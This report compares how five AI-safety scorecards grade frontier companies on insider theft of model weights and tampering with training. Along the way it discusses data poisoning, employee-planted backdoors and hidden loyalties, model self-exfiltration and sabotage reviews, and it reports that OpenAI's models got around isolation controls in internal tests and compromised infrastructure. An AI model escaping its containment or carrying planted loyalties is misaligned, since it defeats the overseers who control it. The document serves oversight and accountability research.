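Eight of the 13 companies passed the theft prevention indicator, which is one of five on mitigations. Readers can infer which eight from the published results, because Wan and colleagues name the companies that passed three of the other four indicators and report that none passed the fourth. Google, for example, has two of the five points. One is for listing its mitigations, so the other must be for theft prevention. By the same reasoning, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and the enterprise AI company Writer also passed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney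 and xAI did not.

These points reward companies for disclosing their protections, however weak. IBM and AI21 Labs passed even though anyone can download the weights of the models they were scored on. A company with excellent protections would fail if it kept them secret.

Google and IBM also improved their scores, but neither scorecard can show whether their security improved. In the pledge study, neither company got the point for keeping weights in a secure environment, but a year later both passed the theft indicator. Wan and colleagues attribute the better results across the industry to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

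Wan and colleagues argue that companies can disclose enough to pass with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both passed, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This weakens the case for saying nothing about protection against theft. However, outsiders are unlikely to learn from a description general enough to publish safely whether a particular group of employees could copy the weights.

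The overall scores depend partly on how much effort companies put into the scoring process. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. All 13 could respond to their initial scores, and their responses raised the average by almost ten points. IBM finished with 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Theft prevention accounts for at most one point of each total.

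Scoring was more consistent than in the pledge study, with two team members agreeing on 89.4% of initial scores. Klyman began a role at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised all scores by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Training data and change logs

Twenty of the index's indicators are about training data, far more than in any of the other scorecards. Companies get points for naming their five largest sources of several kinds of data, including public datasets, licensed material, new material created by people and AI-generated text. They also get points for explaining how they pay data workers and how they process the data they collect.

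This information is useful for disputes about copyright and working conditions, but it is too coarse to reveal tampering. The 250 poisoned documents in the Anthropic experiment would not appear among a company's five largest sources. An insider could also hide such documents in a source the company had already approved and disclosed.

One of these indicators could even help an attacker. It rewards companies for explaining how they carry out each step of their data processing, which can include filtering. Publishing filters in detail would give outsiders some of the advantage that insiders have in getting poisoned data through. It would also let independent researchers look for weaknesses, so it could either strengthen or weaken security.

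Two indicators would be more useful for finding tampering: whether a third party has direct access to the training data, and whether the company describes the data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. An outside researcher with access could search for planted examples, though finding a few hundred documents among billions would still be hard. Of the five points available in this group of indicators, IBM got all five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got one each for disclosing how much data they used, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI got none.

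Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their data. A low score therefore doesn't mean a company has poor internal records.

The index has no indicator on internal changes to training code, data or settings. The closest indicator is whether a company publishes a change log for its model, and all 13 companies passed. These logs list updates that the company chose to announce to customers. Someone who secretly altered a model would be unlikely to add an entry, and the logs do not record which employee changed a reward setting or who approved the change.

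A few other indicators relate to the same risks. Seven companies disclosed which existing models theirs was derived from. If someone found a backdoor in one model, this could help identify others that might have inherited it. The index also gives a point for publishing a whistleblower protection policy, whatever its quality, and another for disclosing major security incidents involving the model. Such a disclosure could reveal an insider theft if the company had noticed it.

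### Newer scorecards

No scorecard published in 2026 appears to grade companies explicitly on insider controls, hidden loyalties or whether their leaders could use AI to seize power. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition comes closest, with a single item on protocols to prevent insiders from seizing political power. Guidelight's 2026 grades cover companies' control of their own AI systems.

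A grader assessing companies on hidden loyalties would have few independent test results to use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that no independent third party audits models for hidden objectives that favour members of the US executive branch. Government testers could look for models that favour their developers, and the military has good reason to look for foreign backdoors, but officials have no incentive to look for models loyal to them.

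The foundation also argues that every institution able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch and keeps its results classified. This claim overlooks testers who work for foreign governments, but it fairly describes the problem within the United States. AI companies may be reluctant to press for such audits because they are competing for government contracts. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025.

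Outside graders could run some tests themselves. Banerjee and Aarne note that a political slant would be the easiest to find. Graders would probably miss a narrow loyalty with a secret trigger, as did the auditors who questioned the Qwen models. To cover that kind of loyalty, a scorecard would have to grade how companies control training. It could include whether executives need a second person's approval to change a training run, and whether anyone outside the company tests its models for hidden goals. Companies could answer both questions yes or no and reveal no more than they already do about theft.

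## Which controls the scorecards cover and where their ratings diverge

Each of the five scorecards touches on at least two of the nine controls against theft and tampering. But no control has its own criterion in more than three scorecards, and three controls don't appear in any.

In the table, "direct" means the graders have a separate criterion for the control. "Part" means a wider criterion covers it, either in its wording or in the graders' definition of its terms. "Absent" means neither applies, even if a company earned credit for the control under another heading. The marks for AI Lab Watch are based on the descriptions of its seven categories in the 2025 version.

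| Control | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | White House scorecard | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Minimal access to weights | Part | Part | Part | Direct | Part |
| Two-person approval of changes to training | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tamper-evident logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
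| Records of where data and saved models came from | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Part |
| Monitoring of staff access | Absent | Part | Absent | Direct | Absent |
| Tests for hidden goals | Part | Part | Part | Absent | Absent |
| Protected reporting channels | Direct | Direct | Absent | Absent | Direct |
| Independent security audits | Part | Direct | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Limiting access to model weights is the only control that all five scorecards cover. The White House scorecard has an indicator for it because the companies explicitly promised it. SaferAI names access controls as one example of a containment measure, and the AI Safety Index grades containment within Risk Treatment. AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index cover access only as part of protecting weights from theft.

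The Index is not marked as covering staff monitoring, because the Future of Life Institute defines its internal monitoring indicator as whether companies can "detect and prevent model misalignment during internal use". Wang and colleagues' White House scorecard is not marked as covering two-person approval, because a company could earn the point for keeping weights in a secure environment without such controls. Anthropic's two-party controls did help it earn that point.

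The three marks for hidden-goal tests are generous. SaferAI's criteria on assurance processes and AI Lab Watch's advice that companies prepare to "catch some schemers" are both about models that develop bad goals by themselves. A company could do well on both without looking for a loyalty that an employee had planted.

The Transparency Index is marked as covering records because it gives companies credit for naming their main data sources and the earlier models they built on, but such a list does not show who added the data.

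AI Lab Watch scored whistleblowing in 2024, but none of its 2025 categories mentions it. Staff vetting is the most surprising absence, since the EU's code of practice requires companies that follow it to do background checks.

### Is theft covered better than tampering?

Of the 45 marks in the table, six are "direct", ten are "part" and 29 are "absent". Four of the nine controls mainly address changes to a model: two-person approval, tamper-evident logs, records of origin and tests for hidden goals. The other five help against both theft and tampering. No control works only against theft, so theft and tampering controls can't be counted separately.

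| Type of control | Possible marks | Direct | Part | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four controls aimed mainly at tampering | 20 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| Five controls that help against both | 25 | 6 | 6 | 48% |

Three of the four marks for tampering come from the hidden-goal tests. Without them, only one of the 20 possible marks is left.

The gap is even wider in the wording of the criteria. Every scorecard has at least one criterion about keeping people from obtaining or copying model weights, but none has a criterion about unauthorised changes to training. Stelling and colleagues describe containment as security "to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration", where self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of the company's systems. AI Lab Watch's aim of protecting "model weights and code" could cover tampering, but Stein-Perlman explains it in terms of theft.

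Some of the marks are debatable. An insider-threat programme often includes vetting, so a more lenient reader might give SaferAI and the White House scorecard partial marks for vetting. Protecting weights from a determined state would also require vetting and monitoring, so the same reader might give AI Lab Watch two more marks. These changes would raise the share for the five general controls from 48% to 64% and leave the share for tampering at 20%.

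The scorecards cover theft much more widely than tampering, but they don't cover insider theft in much depth. Only the White House scorecard has separate indicators for limiting staff access to weights and for detecting insider threats.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced a similar problem with ratings of how responsibly companies treat the environment, their workers and society. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compares six agencies that produce such ratings and divides their disagreement into three parts.

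- **Scope** is what a rating includes. One agency might count a company's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- **Measurement** is how an agency judges something that both include. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
- **Weight** is how much each part counts towards the final rating.

"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, attributed 56% of the disagreement between raters to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. It could calculate these shares because it had hundreds of indicators for hundreds of companies and sorted the indicators into common categories. The AI scorecards have too few companies and criteria in common for this calculation, but separating measurement, scope and weight still helps to explain individual cases.

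SaferAI, for example, gives Microsoft 49% for containment, while AI Lab Watch gives it 0% for extreme security. Different weights cannot explain this gap. SaferAI's 49% combines 75% for defining the measures with 10% for proving that they are sufficient, so any other weighting of the two would produce a score between 10% and 75%. Stein-Perlman's 12% weight for his security category affects Microsoft's overall score but not the zero.

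Much of the 49-point gap comes from a difference in scope. SaferAI assesses whether Microsoft has described the protections it would use at each level of danger, while Stein-Perlman assessed whether it was preparing to withstand attacks by the most capable states. SaferAI's criterion on how strong a company's security needs to be is closer to Stein-Perlman's, and Microsoft scores only 25% on it. Using that score instead closes about half of the gap.

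The remaining differences in ratings probably come from how each scorecard measures. SaferAI gives partial credit for a partial description in one document. Stein-Perlman considered any public information but set a standard so high that most companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 67% for security because it had published evidence for two of the three promises about model weights.

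Google DeepMind's case is simpler because the same people at SaferAI gave both scores, using the same framework and scale. Google scored 63% for security thresholds, the highest of the twelve companies, and 25% for containment measures, which placed it seventh. The scores differ in scope, since the first covers the security target and the second covers the description of how to reach it.

The weights matter if someone combines the two scores. With equal weights, Google would come second on security, behind Amazon. But SaferAI weights containment measures about two and a half times as heavily as thresholds, which would put Google fifth, behind Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and G42. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that weights mattered little across a large number of companies, but they can matter a lot for a company that is strong in one area and weak in another.

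Google's 63% threshold score also depends on how strictly the grader judges measurability. SaferAI gave Google 50% for having a measurable target because the company ties its security to the RAND levels. RAND describes those levels mostly in words, and a stricter grader might want something countable, such as the number of people who can access the weights. A zero for measurability, with nothing else changed, would lower Google's threshold score to 38%, level with Meta and behind G42.

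SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both score whistleblowing directly, and this is where they disagree most clearly over measurement. SaferAI gives xAI 75% and Google DeepMind zero, while the institute gives xAI's policy 1.0 out of 10 and Google's 5.6. The ratings differ because SaferAI reads only the companies' safety frameworks, and xAI made promises about whistleblowing in its framework while Google did not.

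### Comparing the overall rankings

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the size of the gaps between companies, which is useful here because the scorecards use different scales.

Five companies appear both in SaferAI's paper and in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index.

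| Company | SaferAI overall score | Rank | AI Safety Index score | Rank | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For *n* companies without ties, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by *n* × (*n*² − 1):

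1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

This apparently strong agreement is based on only five companies. They can be ranked in 120 orders, five of which would have a correlation of at least 0.9 with SaferAI's list, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time.

The result also depends on the date of the ratings. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 and Meta fifth with 1.10. With that order, the correlation with SaferAI's scores is only 0.7, and unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly about 12% of the time. The winter edition is arguably the fairer comparison, because SaferAI scored 2025 versions of the companies' frameworks. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and a new order could raise or lower the correlation.

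Even the one disagreement in the table would disappear if SaferAI weighted its criteria somewhat differently. SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by less than one percentage point before rounding. Google scores higher on risk treatment (27% to 20%), while Meta scores higher on the other three groups of criteria. Each group makes up a quarter of the score. If risk treatment made up a third and the other groups shared the rest equally, Google would move just ahead of Meta and the correlation would be exactly 1.

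### Comparing the security rankings

Six companies have both a containment score from SaferAI and an extreme security score from AI Lab Watch. Companies with tied scores each get the average of the ranks they span. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all score zero from AI Lab Watch, which puts them across ranks 3 to 6, so each gets 4.5.

The simple formula is unreliable with so many ties. The alternative is to subtract the average rank, 3.5, from each company's two ranks and multiply the results. A positive product means both graders put the company in the same half of the list.

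| Company | SaferAI containment | Rank | AI Lab Watch security | Rank | Product of distances from 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 49% | 1 | 0% | 4.5 | −2.5 × 1 = −2.5 |
| Anthropic | 40% | 2.5 | 3% | 2 | −1 × −1.5 = 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 40% | 2.5 | 0% | 4.5 | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 4 | 5% | 1 | 0.5 × −2.5 = −1.25 |
| Meta | 10% | 5 | 0% | 4.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| xAI | 0% | 6 | 0% | 4.5 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 |

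The products add up to 0.75. The squared distances add up to 17 for SaferAI and 12.5 for AI Lab Watch, and the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 17 × 12.5:

0.75 / 14.58 = 0.05

On these figures, SaferAI's ranking of companies' containment measures is almost no help in predicting AI Lab Watch's ranking of their security. But the two graders' overall scores for the same six companies are closely related, with a correlation of 0.81.

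The 0.05 correlation is very rough, though. Four companies are tied in AI Lab Watch's ranking, so it shows little more than that Google came first and Anthropic second. The correlation would be 0.37 if Stein-Perlman had given Microsoft 1% instead of zero, and 0.34 if Microsoft were left out. The AI Lab Watch scores are also from July 2025, before xAI published the August 2025 framework that SaferAI scored.

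Comparing other pairs of scores helps show where the disagreement comes from. The Summer 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the AI Lab Watch scores.

| Scores compared | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: SaferAI and the Summer 2026 Index | 5 | 0.90 |
| Overall: AI Lab Watch and the Summer 2025 Index | 6 | 0.89 |
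| Overall: SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 |
| Overall: SaferAI and the Winter 2025 Index | 5 | 0.70 |
| Whistleblowing: SaferAI and the Summer 2026 Index | 5 | 0.21 |
| Security: SaferAI's containment measures and the White House scorecard | 8 | 0.70 |
| Security: SaferAI's thresholds and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.68 |
| Security: SaferAI's containment measures and its own thresholds | 12 | 0.22 |
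| Security: SaferAI's containment measures and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.05 |

Much of the disagreement about security seems to come from differences in what the scorecards cover. When SaferAI's threshold scores replace its containment scores, the correlation with AI Lab Watch rises from 0.05 to 0.68. Both sets of scores then concern which attackers a company intends to stop. Ties make the two correlations equally rough, but the change is in the expected direction. Scores on SaferAI's two security criteria also correlate only weakly with each other, at 0.22 across all twelve companies.

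The White House scorecard agrees fairly well with SaferAI's containment scores, and both depend on what companies have written about their current protections. The Transparency Index shows similar agreement with SaferAI. Of the six companies that both scored, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google passed the Index's theft-prevention indicator, and all four have higher containment scores than Meta and xAI, which failed.

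Amazon is the main exception, with SaferAI's highest containment score, 74%, but only one of three points for weight security in the White House scorecard. Wang and colleagues did not count general cloud security, while SaferAI assumed that the security Amazon described applied to all its models. Wang and colleagues also stopped collecting evidence earlier.

### Shared evidence

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI are not fully independent graders, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for Safety Frameworks and some of its evidence. Agreement between them is therefore less convincing than agreement between two independent graders.

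For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute appears to have given its reviewers SaferAI's conclusions as well as its evidence. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet from July of that year, lists percentage scores under SaferAI's criteria and weights. The scores for security thresholds are 43%, 5%, 63%, 38% and 5%. Three of them match the scores in SaferAI's later paper for OpenAI (5%), Google DeepMind (63%) and Meta (38%). For the 2026 edition, the institute says it left all scoring to the reviewers.

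Sharing evidence can also spread mistakes. SaferAI quoted an outdated version of the insider exclusion in Anthropic's policy. If SaferAI passed on an error like that, the institute's reviewers might base their grades on it too. The two scorecards would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. There is no sign that this error reached the Index.

The other scorecards are connected too. The institute's list of safety research expands on AI Lab Watch's, and two researchers worked on both the White House scorecard and the Transparency Index. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have no such obvious link, so the correlation of 0.81 between their overall scores is better evidence of agreement than the 0.9 between SaferAI and the Index.

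However, borrowing does not fully explain the 0.9 correlation. The Safety Frameworks domain makes up only a sixth of the Index's overall score. Averaging the other five domains leaves the five companies in the same order, so the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.9. The list of research papers affects only one of the four indicators in another domain.

A more likely explanation is that all the graders rely heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed policies and a lot of other safety material, which helps them with every grader, while xAI publishes much less. Separate teams can read the same documents and reach similar conclusions without learning anything about practices the documents leave out.

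General impressions of a company may add to this effect. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that rating agencies with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it higher on particular subjects. The same tendency could affect the Index's reviewers, because each gives a single letter grade for a whole domain. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may simply be better in those five, but outsiders would need to see the individual grades to test whether reviewers' general opinions played a part.

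Agreement on the overall ranking is even weaker evidence about security. Within SaferAI's own ratings, the correlation between companies' overall scores and their containment scores is only 0.57. The overall ranking puts Amazon and Microsoft, which have the two best containment scores, behind Meta, which scored 10%.

### The graders' reply

Stelling and colleagues rank Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues note this difference but argue that the scorecards "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety.

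They attribute Meta's lead to differences between its framework and Google's. Meta commits more explicitly to working out how its models could cause a catastrophe, and gives more detail about monitoring them after release. Google more often uses phrases that leave it free to decide later, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other graders also consider safety research and documentation for individual models, where Google does better.

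The Future of Life Institute takes a similar view and describes SaferAI's and Stein-Perlman's work as complementing its own. This view can explain much of the disagreement, since a company that publishes excellent research but a vague framework would be expected to rank differently on a scorecard for research than on one for frameworks.

Differences in subject matter explain the ratings less convincingly where the graders cover the same ground. They cannot explain much of the gap in the Safety Frameworks domain, where the institute uses SaferAI's indicators but still gives Google a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers may have read newer versions of the frameworks, given more weight to risk treatment, or judged the same passages differently. Similarly, on whistleblowing, xAI gets 75% in one scorecard and 1.0 out of 10 in another, so readers will reasonably think that the graders disagree about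 whether its staff have protection.

The scorecards give no single answer to which company best protects its model weights. Amazon ranks first for the security measures it describes, and Google DeepMind ranks first for the targets it sets. Google also leads on preparing for attacks by states, with a score of 5%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft tie for first on the White House pledges if Palantir's default points are left out. None of the graders claims to have determined which company protects its weights best, and a company can truthfully quote whichever result suits it.

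## How far companies' security claims can be checked

Graders work mostly from what companies publish and accept that they can't confirm it. Some other outsiders have more access. Accountants audit companies' security, METR has read documents that Anthropic withholds from the public, and European regulators can demand records. What readers can learn from these checks depends on who chose the checker, what they examined and how much was published.

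### One claim, five kinds of evidence

Suppose a company claims that "changes to training code need two approvals". This rule would make it harder for one engineer to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. The table lists five kinds of evidence for such a claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it would show about the rule | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The company is willing to state the rule publicly | Whether the rule exists, and what counts as training code |
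| Described control | Which code the rule covers, who can approve changes and who can bypass the rule in an emergency | Whether anyone enforces it |
| Test by the company | Whether the rule stopped an engineer acting alone, or how many past changes had two approvals | Anything the company chose not to test or publish |
| Outside attestation with a stated scope | Whether an outsider found the rule working over a given period | Any code outside the scope |
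| Inspection by a body with legal powers | What logs and staff reveal, including things the company would rather hide | Problems the inspectors lack the time or skill to find |

The order is only a rough guide. If a company tried to slip an unapproved change into its own training run and published the result, outsiders would learn more than from a certificate for a different system.

Even with proof that the rule works, two engineers could conspire, or the second could approve changes without reading them. The rule also covers only code, so an engineer might still be able to add poisoned documents to the training data without a second engineer's approval.

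### Controls that companies describe

The closest public equivalent to the two-approval rule is in the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025. For models at its "High" capability threshold, OpenAI says it will require a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving every change to its systems and applications, with records and a way to reverse changes. It adds that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review".

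"Should" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI does not define "critical infrastructure". The term might include training code, or only the networks and machines that run it. Depending on the definition, an engineer who altered a reward setting might not be changing critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, mentions multi-party approval only as an example of an access control for unreleased model weights. It lists training data among the critical assets that OpenAI's security programme protects, but most of the specific measures concern weights. To counter insider threats, OpenAI says it screens and regularly trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity, but it does not explain how deep the screening goes or which activity it monitors.

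Anthropic gave a fuller account in October 2024, when it described its plans for ASL-3 security. It planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason and get another employee's approval, and their permissions would be temporary. Anthropic also planned mandatory code review and multi-party authorisation for production code.

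Those last two measures resemble the two-approval rule, but Anthropic presented them as a way to stop people from copying weights. "Production code" may also exclude the experimental code that researchers use in training. Anthropic planned to require records of origin for software packages but did not mention such records for training data.

Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and wrote that many of the measures were already in place without saying which, so readers couldn't tell which were only planned. Its current policy partly addresses this. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it has in place. It commits to either keeping those safeguards as described or reporting noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report, so outsiders can at least compare one report with the next.

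### Tests that companies run themselves

Anthropic's 2024 plans called for hiring outside specialists to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders and attacks through compromised software suppliers. A simulated insider attack could test the two-approval rule directly, but Anthropic's account of the plans includes no results.

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was preparing another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. OpenAI picked its partner, and the announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for "setting an important example". OpenAI published the announcement before the sprint, so it contains no findings.

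Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. After the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. In one case, it finished a round of model evaluations three days late. In another, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

None of the four concerned insiders or security, but the late evaluations show that a promise can be checked when it sets a measurable requirement. Anthropic had committed to a three-month interval, so anyone with the dates could tell that it had missed the deadline. A reviewer with access to the change records could check a two-approval rule just as easily by counting the approvals. A promise of "strong controls on training" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify anything to count.

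A control can also fail in ways a reader could not predict from its description. OpenAI's listed measures against insider threats include running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so the failure is weaker evidence about its everyday operations.

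### What security certificates examine

OpenAI says it undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits and holds ISO 27001 certification, two common forms of assurance for business software. *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), a trade commentary from State of AI, explains what makes them independent. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2, and a licensed accounting firm, itself subject to peer review, does the audit. For ISO 27001, a national body accredits the organisation that issues the certificate. In both systems, outsiders write and apply the rules, although the company still hires the assessor.

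A Type II audit covers how controls worked over a period, usually several months, rather than on a single day. The report lists the audit's scope and period, the auditor's procedures and any exceptions. An ISO 27001 audit mainly checks whether the company has a sound system for managing security risks.

SOC 2's criteria include the approval of software changes, so an auditor could sample changes to training code and check whether a second person had approved each one. A grader would learn much more from the exceptions, such as three unapproved changes in a sample of 40, than from the words "SOC 2 compliant".

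A SOC 2 auditor checks only the systems within the audit's scope, and companies often seek these audits to reassure customers about the products they buy. OpenAI could pass an audit of the systems that run ChatGPT without the auditor examining its training systems. OpenAI does not state in its governance framework whether the scope includes training code. Companies usually share full SOC 2 reports with customers under confidentiality agreements, so a grader working from public material can tell that an audit took place but not what it covered or found.

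Neither standard requires an auditor to test a model for hidden loyalties or search its training data for poisoned examples. A company could meet every requirement even if its model contained a backdoor that an employee planted before the audit period began.

The standard used in an audit matters as much as the audit's scope. An auditor who measured Anthropic against its ASL-3 security standard as amended in May 2025 would not have had to consider sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic had excluded them. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. This is a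 reasonable argument about theft for biological or chemical misuse, but it does not cover an employee who alters the model.

### OpenAI's commitment to independent audits

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises more than a standard certificate would require. For models at the High threshold, it promises regular outside audits of whether its controls comply with relevant standards and whether they are robust against the threats it has identified. Those threats should include insiders, because OpenAI writes that its security practices are meant to stop both internal and external adversaries. It also promises to publish occasional summaries of findings, fixes and key measurements from internal and independent audits.

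OpenAI has treated some of its models as possibly reaching the High threshold for biological risk since it released ChatGPT Agent in 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a summary of any such audit, though the audits may have taken place privately. OpenAI set no deadline for a summary and did not say who would choose the auditors or whether they would examine training systems, so outsiders can't easily show that it has broken the promise.

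When OpenAI released its revised Preparedness Framework, AI Lab Watch called it clearly better than the old version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance OpenAI had to provide, and so were not much of a commitment.

The audit commitment may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. State of AI points out that OpenAI does not have to warn customers who rely on the framework before rewriting it. A grader who gave credit for the commitment in 2025 would need to check whether the new version keeps it.

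### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic promises two kinds of outside review. The first is a yearly check by a third party, commissioned by Anthropic, on whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm, for example, that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and sent them to the board. Anthropic did not promise to publish the results, and none appear to be public.

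The second kind covers the Risk Reports themselves and has produced more public evidence. METR has reviewed three Anthropic documents, including reports published before the current system began.

| METR's review | Subject | What Anthropic shared | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials, and further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation | The redactions were justified on balance |
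| March 2026 | The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | The evidence was generally clear, with room for more analysis in places |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | Additional non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |

METR (2025) reported that both Anthropic's pilot report and METR's own review went through several revisions as the two organizations exchanged questions and evidence. This probably improved the report, but readers of the final text can't easily tell which weaknesses METR had found in the drafts. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions, with an appendix describing its review process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the information was adequate and how rigorous the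 analysis was.

The May review shows that a reviewer who depends on the company for access can still disagree with it publicly. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think that the report adequately supported this claim, though the risk could still be low.

"Sabotage" in these reports means harmful actions by an AI model, not by an employee. The reviews therefore provide no direct evidence about whether Anthropic vets its staff, limits their access or requires two approvals. They do show that a company can give outsiders sensitive documents and let them publish a judgement without making the documents public.

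Anthropic's current rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. The company chooses them, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers receive at least the part of the report they are reviewing, with almost no redactions, and have 30 days to comment. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

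A Risk Report must discuss security measures and how effective they are, so a future review could examine controls on staff. However, Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing for dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour. Someone with that background may be good at judging whether a model is hiding its abilities but have little experience of auditing access logs. Anthropic could solve this by giving the security section to a different reviewer, which its policy allows.

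Such reviews are rarely compulsory. Anthropic must arrange one if a Risk Report covers a model that meets the policy's definition of being able to automate AI research, and if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. The blogger Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

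METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

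In that study, METR asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm inside a company. An investigator could ask the same about a human insider. No outside reviewer appears to have published findings on a frontier AI company's defences against its own staff, or on who can change its training runs.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and the voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. ASIS International lists the code's four requirements on insider threats:

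- Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or alter unreleased models or the systems that manage them.
- Training for staff on recognising and reporting insider threats.
- Isolated environments around models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.
- Checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The last requirement addresses training integrity more directly than any criterion in the five scorecards. The first requirement also goes beyond theft because it covers people who can alter a model as well as those who can read it.

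OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly as the public summary that the code calls for. Under insider threats, the framework covers screening, training, isolated environments and monitoring, but does not mention checking training data. OpenAI describes its list of security measures as non-exhaustive, so it may well do these checks, but a grader can't tell from the summary. Under security assurance, OpenAI lists simulated attacks, vulnerability scanning, audits and certificates, but gives no results.

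The European Commission's AI Office gets more information from companies than graders do. As Stelling and colleagues note, companies that sign the code must give the office their frameworks. According to the law firm BCLP, they must also submit a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it in the EU, and notify the office of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

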